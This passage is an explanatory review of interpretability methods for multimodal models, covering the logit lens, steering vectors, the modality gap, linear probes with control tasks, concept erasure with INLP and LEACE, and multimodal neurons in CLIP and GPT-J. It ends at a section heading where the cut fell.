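Similarity alone doesn't reveal what two vectors have in common. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, gives a rough answer in words. A transformer normally chooses its next token by comparing the last layer's vector with one output vector, or unembedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens performs that comparison early, at an intermediate layer $\ell$:

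$$p(\cdot \mid h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step (which Wu and colleagues leave out of their formula), and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "dog" gets the highest probability at an image token, the vector at that token matches the output direction for "dog" better than the direction for any other token.

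Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3, a model trained mainly on English, 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word, even though the model had to output Chinese. The pattern reversed in a model trained mainly on Chinese, whose middle layers were closer to Chinese when it processed English.

In BLOOM, the tokens closest to the middle-layer activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, even though translations had passed the similarity test in that model. The logit lens can therefore miss a shared space, because it works only when the space aligns with the output vocabulary. This alignment seems to depend on one language having dominated the training.

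The results for images were mixed. When Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest token was the right colour word at just over 20% of positions in the best layers. However, the question "What is the color in the image?" came before the image, so it could influence the image tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) found in other models that a preceding instruction to attend to colour strengthens the colour information in an object's image tokens, so the question may have raised LLaVA's figure. Studies that compare images with text should use the same neutral prompt throughout, or put the image first.

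In ordinary photographs, LLaVA's image tokens matched the label of the object they covered far better than a random label. Chameleon's matched the correct label better in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chameleon therefore passes the test for whole images and captions but mostly fails it for individual patches.

### Steering with words

Wu and colleagues used steering to test whether later layers use the similarity between modalities or whether it is just a by-product of training. In text, they added the difference between a model's vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish or Chinese passages. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did.

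For images, they showed Chameleon a picture containing two colours and tried to make it report a third in place of one of them. If the picture was half red and half blue, for example, they replaced the vectors at the red patches, from some layer onwards, with the unembedding of "green" minus that of "red". They then asked which two colours the picture contained, and counted the attempt as a success only if Chameleon named both green and blue. With the best starting layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases.

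The second colour was there to control for word bias. Inserting the vector for "green" might make the model say "green" whatever the question, but then it would also get the untouched half wrong. This control rules out a bias that overrides everything else, but it leaves a simpler explanation. Later layers could copy the inserted word into the answer and get "blue" from the intact half in the usual way, without treating the inserted vector as a perceived colour. Wu and colleagues tried questions that would need more reasoning, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer those even without the intervention.

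The experiment with sounds avoids this problem. The researchers played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the unembedding of another animal's name minus that of the animal heard, scaled by a constant. Adding a non-mammal's name to a mammal's sound made "yes" less likely, and adding a mammal's name to a non-mammal's sound made it more likely. Both effects grew with the size of the added vector. Copying can't explain the result, because the added name was never the answer. Neither can a general push towards "no", because that would not have made "yes" more likely for non-mammals' sounds. Later layers must have used the vector as information about which animal it was.

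These experiments show that a vector taken from a word can change a model's answer about a picture or a sound, which similarity alone can't show. But they don't show that a photograph normally produces such a vector. In Chameleon, steering with colour words worked well even though the representations of image patches barely resembled those of the words for what the patches showed, so the intervention may have worked through a pathway that the model seldom uses for ordinary photographs.

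Wu and colleagues added vectors or replaced them with other informative ones, so they too did not test the effect of removing a shared component. Their results are evidence of a shared space that later layers can use, but they don't show whether any shared component is necessary for recognition.

### What weakens cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the whole vector as one object, so anything large and common to all inputs can dominate it. In many transformers, a few dimensions have large values for almost every input. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part with squared length 9 and a perpendicular part, with squared length 1, that carries the meaning. Suppose also that the meaning parts have a cosine of 0.8 for matching inputs and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines of the whole vectors are then

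$$\frac{9 + 0.8}{10} = 0.98 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{9 + 0}{10} = 0.90.$$

Unrelated inputs score 0.90, so the 0.98 alone is weak evidence of a shared space. The difference of only 0.08 could suggest that the two modalities have little in common, although their meaning parts are very similar. Subtracting the baseline, as Wu and colleagues do, accounts for the high score of unrelated inputs but still understates this similarity. Subtracting the average vector before computing the cosine would correct both problems in this example.

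Similarity can also be low because two modalities share only a few neurons, so Lin and colleagues looked for individual neurons that represent both audio and text.

The part common to all images may also differ from the part common to all text. In the same example, suppose these two parts are perpendicular. A photograph of a dog then has a cosine of 0.08 with the word "dog" and 0 with an unrelated word, so the inequality still holds. But the photograph is much closer to an unrelated photograph, such as one of a kettle, with a cosine of 0.90. A model can therefore pass the test of Wu and colleagues even if images and text occupy separate regions.

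Researchers call this separation the modality gap. The best-known examples come from dual encoders such as CLIP, which have one network for images and another for text. Training pulls the two networks' outputs together for matching pairs, yet image vectors and text vectors still end up in separate cones. Dual encoders also have a shared space without shared components, so damage to CLIP's image encoder can't affect how its text encoder processes a caption.

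Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, studied what causes the gap between image and text vectors in six dual encoders. According to earlier work they cite, a few coordinates account for most of the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. Previous attempts to close the gap by shifting the averages together or deleting those coordinates mostly made the models worse at matching images with text. In their own tests, images and text remained well separated even after the averages were made to coincide.

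The paper breaks the vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find features that respond to only one modality, even in models trained to align the two. Dhimoïla and colleagues reasoned that a concept common to both should have the same average strength in both. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, this means

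$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big].$$

They added a small reward during training for giving a photograph and its caption similar feature activations, rather than imposing this equation directly. The equation would be a weak test by itself, since a feature could respond to dogs in images and to weekdays in text with equal average strength.

With this change, most features responded to both modalities at moderate strength, and a few very strong ones responded to images only or text only. The strong features acted much like the separate common parts in the example above. Removing all the single-modality features nearly closed the gap, and most models could still match images with text. On the paper's measure, recall changed by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models, but by 0.125 in the smaller of the two original CLIP models, which seems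 too much to dismiss as harmless.

The reward might have created the shared features it was supposed to find. The researchers checked this on artificial data whose true features they knew. The reward raised the accuracy of the recovered features from 0.29 to 0.52 when the features were identical across modalities, and made no difference when they differed. This is reassuring, though 0.52 is far from perfect. On the real models, the two kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the vectors about equally well but differed in how much appeared to be shared. The choice of autoencoder can therefore determine whether "dog" appears as one shared feature or two separate ones.

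Dhimoïla and colleagues worked with reconstructed vectors, which lost between about 12% and 26% of the variation in the originals. They tested only dual encoders and say it is an open question whether the same structure exists in models that generate text. In a decoder such as LLaVA's, any later layer can bring images and words together or keep them apart. For such models, it is sensible to subtract each modality's average from its vectors before comparing them, and to report the similarities within each modality as well as between modalities.

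### Workspace claims in 2026

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made a stronger claim about the middle layers. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share information by posting it in one place. According to the summary in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the layers between about 35% and 80% of the network's depth hold a small set of representations that can be read as words, which the model uses for internal reasoning and passes on to later layers. In this account, earlier layers process the input and later ones prepare the output. Gurnee and colleagues studied text, code and images. If every modality wrote to the same workspace, it would be an obvious candidate for a hub.

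They found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. The logit lens takes for granted that an intermediate vector already has the format of the final layer. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at one layer alters, on average, the vectors at a later layer, both at the same position and at subsequent ones. It then uses this estimate to interpret the intermediate vector. It also provides a direction $d$ for each word, which makes a causal test possible. If $d$ has length 1, the operation

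$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

removes whatever the residual stream contains along that direction.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies this operation to Qwen, a standard language model, and to Ouro and Huginn, two models that run the same layers repeatedly. With the direction for the concept a prompt was about removed, Qwen still gave 72% of the answers it had previously got right, Ouro 71% and Huginn 61%. Removing an unrelated word's direction changed no answers in any of them, so the effect is specific to the concept. Most answers may have stayed correct because the information was also present in other directions, or because later layers restored it. Removing ten directions at once, chosen to reconstruct as much of the vector as possible, lowered Qwen's figure only to 64%.

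*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that goes against the workspace account. It divides the difference in activations between two runs into a workspace part, built from the Jacobian lens's word directions, and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder between the runs reduced the model's acceptance rate, the outcome of interest, to zero, as did swapping everything. Swapping only the workspace part left the rate at 45% to 47%. In this task, the answer therefore depended on activity outside the part that can be read as words. However, this result depends on the method of division, because both parts had a large effect when the paper divided the same vectors with a sparse autoencoder.

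All these tests used text. Fan and colleagues looked for a workspace in Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model with a 48-layer decoder, using the simpler logit lens at the audio positions. These positions come before the question and the answer options, so the answer can't have been copied from that text. The researchers kept the written text identical and varied the sound, using the right clip, a different clip of the same category or silence. For each of the four options, they took the best rank its first token reached at any audio position in the middle layers, and treated the best-ranked option as the prediction. Accuracy, balanced across answer positions, was 40.0% with the right clip, 32.2% with a different clip and 21.8% with silence, compared with 25% for guessing.

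The sound clearly matters, but the word for the answer is seldom easy to read from the activations. With the right clip, its median best rank was 2,297th out of about 152,000 tokens. The researchers selected the most striking examples. In one, the clip contained a roar, "lion" appeared in the middle layers, and the model answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the clip with the model's own written caption of it, "lion" hardly appeared outside the printed option, and the model answered "wolf".

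To test whether the model uses this information, Fan and colleagues took clips it answered correctly and blanked out the audio so that it answered wrongly. They then copied activations at the audio positions from the intact run into the blanked one. Copying the early layers restored the right answer for 10 of 10 clips, the middle layers for 9, and the last fifth of the layers for none. By the last layers, the information needed from the audio has already reached the later text positions, so restoring the audio positions doesn't help. The result shows that the model uses the sound before the last layers but, as Fan and colleagues note, doesn't single out the middle layers. Because they copied audio activations only into other audio runs, the experiment also can't show that text and sound share a representation.

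They also deleted one layer at a time and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Removing the first decoder layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while removing any interior layer lowered it by at most 10. They conclude that the first layer takes in the sound and that the interior layers jointly find the answer. Later layers may have compensated for the missing one, though, so the small drops don't rule out any interior layer as part of a hub. The conclusion about the first layer is less secure, because every question was about a sound and they ran no text-only task for comparison.

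## Training probes for a concept across input types

Cosine similarity can miss a concept that takes up only a few small dimensions, but a probe learns from labelled examples which dimensions represent that concept. Researchers can also train a probe on one modality and test it on another to check, for example, whether the activations represent "dog" in the same form for sentences and photographs.

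### Training and testing a probe

The procedure starts with labelled inputs, some containing a dog and some not. The experimenters run each input through the network, record the residual stream at every layer, and reduce it to one vector $h$ per layer. For text they can use the vector at the last token, which is one option in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). For images, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, averaged the vectors at all image tokens. At each layer the experimenters then fit a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression,

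$$P(\text{dog} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only $w$, a direction in activation space, and $b$, which sets the threshold for answering "dog". Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of training.

A probe's accuracy on its training inputs means very little. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained emotion probes on 125 examples per modality, in a model whose vectors have 3,584 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

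Even held-out accuracy can mislead, because if one actor recorded most of the angry lines, a probe for anger may learn that actor's voice. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of tone of voice in audio-language models, therefore never puts the same speaker in both the training and test sets. It also trains the same probes on an audio encoder with random weights, because architecture, preprocessing and dataset composition can account for part of a probe's score.

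Rajaram and colleagues trained probes inside the decoder of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy was high throughout the decoder and comparable to that of classifiers trained on the outputs of strong image encoders. The decoder's image tokens clearly carry information about what a photograph shows, but this doesn't show whether they carry it in the same form as text does.

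### Transfer between modalities

Researchers train a probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$ on text alone and apply them unchanged to activations from images or sound. They also train on images or sound and test on text. If the probe still works, some direction separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it in both modalities.

Successful transfer doesn't require a shared component. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023), a linear classifier trained on the image vectors of a dual encoder classified 70.86% of ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy was 85.24% when it was given text vectors instead, presumably because a class description is less ambiguous than a photograph. Dual encoders have no shared components, so the classifier must have relied on the shared space alone.

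A probe's failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because its direction may carry over even when its threshold doesn't. Suppose a probe trained on text gives sentences about dogs a score of $+2$ and other sentences $-2$, and that something common to all photographs adds 5 to their scores. Photographs of dogs then score $+7$ and other photographs $+3$. The probe labels every photograph "dog" and is only 50% accurate on a balanced set, although its direction separates the photographs perfectly. Subtracting the photographs' average score removes the offset, provided dogs are about as common in the photographs as in the text. Researchers can also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random photograph of a dog scores higher than a random photograph without one.

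A probe's threshold can fail to transfer even between text datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on one model's activations to detect harmful requests kept their AUC on models derived from it. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work well on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

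A probe may also fail to transfer because it relied on a direction specific to the training modality when a shared one was available. Training on images and text together doesn't solve this, since the probe can add an image direction to a text direction and do well on both. Training on two modalities and testing on a third is a better check of whether the probe uses a shared direction.

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, ran the transfer test on image encoders. These accept only images, so the researchers presented words such as "horse" as pictures of text in varied fonts, sizes and backgrounds. At each layer, they trained a classifier on photographs from 143 classes and tested it on pictures of the class names, then did the reverse. In CLIP's image encoder, recognition of photographs began to rise steeply at 40% of the network's depth and recognition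 of words at 60%, but transfer between them began to rise noticeably only after 90%.

In DINO and MAE, two encoders of similar size trained without captions, probes trained and tested on the same modality did well by 60% to 70% of the depth, but transfer between modalities stayed near chance at every layer. Good probes for each modality separately are therefore not evidence of a common representation. Captions aren't necessary for a common representation, though, since a DINO model with seven times as many parameters and more training data did show measurable transfer.

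Wang and colleagues tested transfer between text, sound and images in Qwen2.5-Omni, using five emotions. Accuracy was above the 20% expected from guessing for all six combinations of training and test modality. It was highest from images to text (56.8%) and from sound to text (55.8%). Moving a probe between two text datasets lowered its accuracy by 16.49 percentage points, and changing the modality lowered it by a further 26.09. Some of that further loss may come from offsets like the one above, because the researchers centred the test vectors on the average of the training modality.

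Most of what transferred was information about valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). When Wang and colleagues removed the directions for both, five-way transfer fell to 17.6%, about chance. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so these probes offer little evidence that the model has a shared representation of anger in particular.

Models also differ in whether a direction taken from text affects how they process an image. Rajaram and colleagues computed vectors from photographs and added them at LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, which steered its descriptions from one class towards another. Vectors derived from the class names did no better than random ones. Vectors derived from colour words had worked in Chameleon, so neither result holds for vision-language models in general.

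*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that text and images match in the vision-language model Gemma 3 4B, at a far earlier layer than Karki and colleagues found. The researchers took the model's vector for a word such as "Jupiter", searched for an image whose vector at the same layer aligned with it, and checked whether the image was recognisable. Without a hint about the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. The images were also made to fit the word's vector, and ordinary photographs of Jupiter may not fit it.

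### Control labels and selectivity

A probe can partly learn a task on its own instead of finding the answer in the activations. If the activations identify each breed, a flexible probe can memorise that poodles and spaniels are dogs, even if the network has no representation of dogs in general.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to account for a probe's ability to memorise labels. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they picked one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control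 labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Almost all of the extra flexibility went into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The usual remedy is dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

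Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

In a hypothetical example, two probes sort photographs of 200 breeds into ten kinds of animal. For the control labels, the experimenters assign each breed to one of the ten kinds at random.

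| | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 92% | 85% | 7 |
| Probe B | 80% | 45% | 35 |

Probe A could have reached most of its 92% accuracy by memorising breeds. Probe B is much worse at memorising, so more of its accuracy must come from something that the activations for breeds of the same kind have in common. Probe B is therefore better evidence that the network represents kinds of animal, despite its lower accuracy.

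The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test set, such as a breed or a speaker. If the experimenters randomly labeled each photograph instead, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, and every probe would look selective.

The choice of control also depends on the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer. Patching in states from early positions succeeds more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had higher AUCs than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For emotion in speech, the equivalent would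 be to shuffle the labels among recordings by the same speaker.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, which by Hewitt and Liang's measure would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because random labels are easier to memorise when a network's activations clearly identify words. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Testing on breeds absent from the training set checks for memorising more directly.

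### Information the network doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The words in the probe's test set had not appeared in its training set, so it could not have memorised them.

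Much of the information had come from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the researchers used the ordinary data but started from random word vectors, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Multimodal models inherit information in the same way, because developers usually train the encoder first. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs questions with irrelevant images and probes the adapter's output in 13 models. The probes identified which of 20 categories the irrelevant image belonged to with 74.4% to 78.5% accuracy. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the visual encoding of number stayed linear even where the models' mapping from quantities to number symbols had broken down.

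High probe accuracy at every layer also doesn't help locate a concept. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes in Chameleon could tell spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but interventions had a localised effect, centred on layer 5. The two sets of problems probably differ in vocabulary, which would make them easy to distinguish at any layer.

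Wang and colleagues compared probing with steering at each layer of three models. The best layer for probing and the best layer for steering were seven, ten and nine layers apart. In Qwen2.5-Omni, transfer to text peaked at the last layer, but adding the direction for joy there raised the probability of joy in the output, as judged by a separate classifier, by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15.

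The paper's headline figure of a 26-fold difference compares steering the last layer alone with steering four layers together. The last layer is also a poor place to steer, because no later layer can use the change. Probe accuracy still correlated with the steering effect across layers (0.36 to 0.55), so it was a rough guide to where steering would work.

A probe's weights are also an unreliable guide to what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder and found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

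### Erasing what a probe can decode

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that removes the information probes can decode and measures how the network's behaviour changes. The method is a form of ablation that removes a set of directions.

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), experimenters train a linear probe for a concept with two values and project the probe's direction out of every vector, as the Jacobian-lens tests did with word directions. Every vector then has a value of zero along that direction. A second probe trained on the new vectors often still does better than guessing, because other directions also carry information about the concept. The experimenters remove that probe's direction too, and repeat the process until no new linear probe does much better than always giving the most common answer. They then pass the altered vectors through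 the rest of the network.

Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. They also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its later layers. If performance recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

They applied the method to six properties, including grammatical ones, in BERT, a language model that predicted words with about 94% accuracy when the words were visible in its input. Probes found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, 26 points better than always giving the most common answer, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. For named entities, such as people and places, the probe was only 7 points better than always giving the most common answer, yet erasing that information lowered word prediction accuracy by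 11 points.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because six properties are very few and raw accuracy favours properties with one dominant answer. Subtracting the score for always giving the most common answer raises the correlation on the same data to about 0.77. The damage also exactly tracks the number of directions removed, which ranged from 738 for grammatical relations to 22 for the ends of phrases. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model may not use what a probe can decode, since they were easy to decode and erasing them did no harm.

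BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP and two methods that remove far fewer directions. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after erasure with INLP and with LEACE, one of those two methods, alongside accuracy after removing equal numbers of random directions. Accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

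| Property erased | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74% | 4.67% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP had chosen, so INLP's large effects there aren't evidence that BERT uses those properties. With LEACE, targeted erasure always did more damage than random erasure. LEACE also gave much smaller estimates of how much BERT relies on each property. For grammatical relations, the drop was 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP.

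LEACE does the erasure in one step. For a concept that is either present or absent, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula, here with $h$ for the vector,

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix and $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the space so that all directions vary equally. $P$ then keeps only the direction in which inputs with and without the concept differ on average. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling, and subtracting the result from $h$ leaves both groups with the same average. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, and the method changes the vectors as little as possible.

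The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a small example in which a nonlinear classifier still separates the groups after LEACE. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that probes can often recover a property at later layers after INLP has removed it from an earlier one. So if erasing a concept has no effect, the network may still be using the information about it that remains.

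Erasure can also remove too much. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates that if the directions for "dog" and "barking" have a cosine of $\rho$, projecting out "barking" shortens "dog" to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. With $\rho = 0.6$, that leaves 80%. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that every leading method it tested had a trade-off between removing a concept completely and leaving everything else intact. It also found that changing a concept to another value was more reliable than removing it.

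With several modalities, the effect of erasure depends on which data it is fitted to. Suppose the presence of a dog shifts image vectors by $u$ and text vectors by $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, and the other variation is equal in all directions. LEACE fitted to a balanced mixture of images and text removes only the direction $u + v$. This leaves a shift of $(u-v)/2$ in images and $(v-u)/2$ in text. These shifts cancel in the mixture, but a probe trained on images alone can still detect dogs. Researchers should therefore check the erasure within each modality.

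Researchers can also test for a hub by fitting the erasure to text alone and applying it while the network processes photographs. If recognition falls further than it does after removing random directions, the network probably uses the same direction for text and photographs.

### When to trust a probe and when an ablation

With suitable controls, a probe is better than ablation for testing whether information about dogs reaches a layer. Ablating the layer could change nothing or ruin every answer, and neither result would show whether the layer contained that information. Probes are also better for comparing how two modalities represent a concept, since an ablation can harm recognition from both even if their representations have nothing in common.

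Testing whether recognition depends on a component requires ablation, because even a highly accurate probe can't show this. Choosing among layers also requires ablation when probes succeed at all of them.

A probe can also fail where an intervention has a large effect, as in the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a network can't use information a probe fails to find is too strong for linear probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. A failed linear probe is therefore a poor reason to leave a component out of an ablation study.

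## Choosing which units to remove

A probe can narrow the search for a shared component to a few layers, but researchers must still decide exactly what to ablate. A whole layer handles too many concepts, while a single neuron may carry only a small part of one. Attention heads, directions in activation space and the features of a sparse autoencoder fall between these extremes.

### Comparing the candidates

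A neuron is the simplest component to remove. It has one activation and one value vector, so setting the activation to zero removes a single known term from the residual stream. The main difficulty is polysemanticity. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, cite a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Removing it to study the model's Korean would also interfere with the model's processing of the other three.

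Some concepts have no neuron of their own. According to OpenAI's 2021 announcement *Multimodal neurons*, the image-text model CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in photographs the researchers had taken, but the researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

A direction can capture a concept that is spread over many neurons. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This takes labelled examples, and the result includes everything that differs between the two sets. If the dog examples are outdoors more often than the others, the direction for "dog" will partly represent "outdoors". Several components may also write to the same direction, so a later layer can restore what the experimenter removed.

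A decoder with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has only 1,024 heads, few enough to test individually. But heads move information between positions, so removing one may leave a representation intact and only block access to it, as when Farah and McClelland cut the connections from names to visual meaning.

Testing every layer is even easier, but removing a layer can hardly be selective, because it removes thousands of neurons and all of the layer's attention heads.

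### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person, such as Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider".

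They worked out what each neuron responded to from three kinds of evidence: images they had optimised to activate it, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%. Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to concepts that had little in common except similar spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

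All of these inputs were pictures. Goh and colleagues used "text" to mean words shown in images, and they did not analyze CLIP's separate text encoder. The neurons therefore connect photographs with pictures of words, which is a real abstraction but doesn't make them shared between an image modality and a text modality. Karki and colleagues' probes transferred between photographs and printed words only near the end of CLIP's image encoder, which is consistent with finding such neurons in a late layer.

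Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can also give the wrong idea of what it responds to. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations. Medium activations, which are much more common, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

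The evidence that these neurons affect CLIP's answers was less direct. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% probability. Written words can override the rest of an image, but this attack changes many neurons at once.

### Neurons that turn images into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for shared neurons in a model whose parts had been trained separately, then removed the ones they found. The image encoder, BEIT, had learned from images alone, and the language model, GPT-J, had learned from text alone. A single linear layer connected the two and was trained on captioned photographs while GPT-J stayed frozen. Any neuron in GPT-J that turns a picture of a horse into the word "horse" must therefore have learned its output from text.

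To test whether the linear layer had already done the translation, the researchers found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each of its output vectors for 1,000 photographs. They used CLIPScore, a CLIP-based similarity measure, to score how well these words fitted each photograph. The average was 19.17, about the same as the 19.22 for words nearest to random vectors. They concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J. The linear layer's output must still contain the information about the horse, but in a form that doesn't resemble the word.

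To find the neurons responsible, they gave neuron $k$ a score for each word $c$ in the caption,

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's input to its nonlinear function and $y_c$ is the model's raw score for the word, or logit. The derivative estimates how much the logit changes for each unit of $Z_k$, so the product estimates how far the logit would fall if $Z_k$ were zero. A neuron with $Z_k = 4$ and a derivative of 0.5 scores 2. One with $Z_k = 10$ and a derivative of zero scores 0, however strongly it responds to the image. The estimate is rough, because it treats the effect of a large change as a straight-line extension of the effect of a small one. But a single backward pass computes it for every neuron, and GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, or about 459,000 in all.

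For each photograph, the researchers took the 100 neurons with the highest scores and compared their value vectors with the vocabulary, as in the logit lens. For about half of the neurons, most of the ten closest tokens were English words. The words from the best neuron for each image had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, nearly as high as the model's own captions (23.62). Words from neurons paired with the wrong images averaged 21.74. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

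Schwettmann and colleagues then removed neurons in order of their scores and measured the probability of the caption word. Removing 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered that probability by 80% on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had little effect.

This was good evidence that GPT-J relies heavily on a small share of its neurons to name what a photograph shows. However, the ablation covered only captioning, so it did not test whether GPT-J also relies on these neurons to interpret the written word "horse". A neuron that only helps to output the word would also score highly.

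### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

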